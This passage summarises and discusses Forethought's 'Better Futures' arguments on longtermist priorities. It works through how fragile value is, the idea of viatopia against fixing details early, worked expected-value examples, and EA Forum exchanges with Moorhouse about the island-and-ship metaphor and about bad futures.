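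Forethought uses similar reasoning to argue against the conclusion that we should all seek power. Suppose nobody else will ever share your values, and the future is on course to achieve only 10^(−8) of the value it would have if you controlled everything. If you spend your life increasing your power a hundredfold, you might raise this to 10^(−6). Now suppose that many people would converge on the right values, with s at 0.8 and f at 0.1. Then you can do as much good by raising the chance of survival by one in a hundred thousand. Forethought thinks a lifetime of work could achieve more than that, so it advises people to act mainly as if broad convergence is possible.

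Both arguments assume that the best feasible future is equally valuable in the two cases. This is reasonable if the cases differ only in how people behave. If they involve different moral theories, we again need a common unit to compare value between them. For example, if the best future on the fragile theory is worth 10^10 times as much as the best future on the other theory, then going from 10^(−10) to 10^(−9) of the fragile theory's best future is worth nine times the other theory's best future.

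### Fixing details or keeping them open

MacAskill favours aiming for what he calls viatopia, a state of society from which people can guide themselves towards the best futures, whatever those turn out to be. In viatopia, the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views flourish, most options are still open, and people make major decisions after careful thought. He prefers this to settling a detail now, which may appeal to someone who thinks the detail is crucial and wants to prevent others from getting it wrong.

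The value lost under each of these strategies depends on how fragile value is. Suppose the value of the future depends on five independent details. If people fix the details now, they have a 70 per cent chance of getting each one right. If they wait and reflect, the chance rises to 95 per cent, but there is a 30 per cent risk that a war or a dictator destroys all value first. The table gives the expected value of each strategy.

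| Share of value that each mistake removes | Fix the details now | Keep them open |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 5% | 0.93 | 0.69 |

If each mistake is disastrous, waiting is better than fixing the details now unless the risk of losing everything is above about 74 per cent. If mistakes hardly matter, that threshold falls to about 6 per cent. Fragility therefore favours waiting, provided that reflection brings people at least somewhat closer to the right values. If reflection left the chance of getting each detail right at 70 per cent, waiting would yield only 0.15 in the first row.

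Keeping options open also requires some fixed rules, because without them people could seize power or carry out threats. But people disagree about what counts as keeping options open. Moorhouse contrasts those who think a great future must continue recognisably human values with those who think it must be radically different, and perhaps belong to beings other than us. The first group would see a rule that protects human control as cautious, while the second would see it as a permanent mistake.

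MacAskill sees a further problem. If value is a product, it is better for successes to come together, and that is more likely with a single decision-maker. Suppose each of five factors has a 50 per cent chance of being perfect and is otherwise worthless. If five independent groups each decide one factor, the chance that all five are perfect is 1 in 32. If one ruler decides them all and gets either everything right or everything wrong, the chance is 1 in 2. MacAskill feels torn about this, because he shares the usual preference for liberal and decentralised societies. But a 50 per cent chance is generous to the ruler. If a ruler has only a 1 per cent chance of having the right values, as Forethought's doubts about convergence suggest is possible, the five groups are about three times as likely to get all five factors right.

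### Conclusions that hold on many theories

A practical conclusion can be robust in the sense that many moral theories support it, even if those theories are themselves fragile. For example, views with very different structures, most of them fragile in some way, agree that people should not carry out threats to cause suffering.

Many theories also agree that the stakes are astronomical. On a linear view, the gap in value between extinction and the best feasible future grows with every star we could reach. The same is true on the threshold ordering, as long as the extra lives are above the threshold. It is nearly true on the Saturation View if near-copies keep most of their value until there are enormous numbers of them. The main exceptions are views with a low upper limit on value, because a few star systems are enough to get close to that limit.

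People who agree about the stakes can still disagree about what to do. A hedonist with a linear view wants endless copies of the best experience, while a defender of the Saturation View thinks this would waste nearly all the value the future could have. Both have reason to prevent extinction and a whimsical dictatorship, but not to support each other's plans for the galaxies.

Some theories don't support even preventing extinction. A commenter on MacAskill's post argued that survival is good only if the future is good, whereas making the future better is good in any case. That is true by definition, but a policy meant to make the future better may not do so. Giving legal rights to digital minds might protect them from abuse, but it might also leave humans a powerless minority. Another commenter thought that preventing extinction is often the most robust option, because it is so hard to find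 anything else that reliably makes the future better.

### The island and the ship

In *Better Futures Highlight Week*, Tremlett (2026) invited EA Forum readers to put questions and criticisms to Moorhouse. One reader accepted that the target is narrow but rejected the picture of an expedition to an island. He saw society instead as a ship already moving through better and worse regions of the sea. Since the ship will probably never reach the island on Forethought's own account, he suggested improving the ship and looking for good regions that are easy to reach and hard to drift out of.

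Moorhouse agreed that the image of a voyage misleads in several ways. It suggests that a voyage fails unless it arrives, although life on board can be good or bad in the meantime. It divides futures into successes and failures, although their value may vary continuously. And the value of a history might depend partly on the route. He said that no one should simply maximise the chance of a great future, since this might mean giving one person all the power and hoping for the best. He described asking whether an action makes great futures more likely as a rule of thumb for finding actions with high expected value, which aren't always the right actions.

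He hopes that aiming for a great future and making steady improvements will usually involve the same actions, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power. The reader replied by recommending Gerald Gaus's *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, which discusses cases where the best nearby improvement lies in the opposite direction from the ideal.

Another participant expected future people to change so much that the future would be neutral on average, and objected that the series ignores bad futures. Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill had left them out to keep the argument focused, not because they are unlikely. Including bad futures can change priorities. Suppose that, if we survive, there is a 10 per cent chance that the future is worth −1, and that it is otherwise worth 0.1. Then f is −0.01, and raising the chance of survival makes the expected value of the future worse. Reducing the chance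 of the bad future from 10 to 5 per cent would raise f to 0.045, so raising the chance of survival would then increase expected value.

The same participant doubted that anything we do now could have effects for millions of years. Moorhouse thinks such effects are plausible enough to influence what we prioritise, but he finds that his choice of what to work on rarely depends on them, because the same problems could matter enormously within our own lifetimes. That reason applies to work against dictatorship or war, but not to correcting a subtle error in how people will use distant galaxies, since almost all the benefit would come long after everyone now alive has died.

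The two approaches can also conflict over how to divide up outer space. Giving every living person an equal share that they can never sell might make the next century fairer and more peaceful, but it would also rule out trades through which people with different values could each get most of what they want. Someone aiming for a good future may therefore welcome the policy, while someone who still hopes for a near-best one has a strong reason to oppose it.
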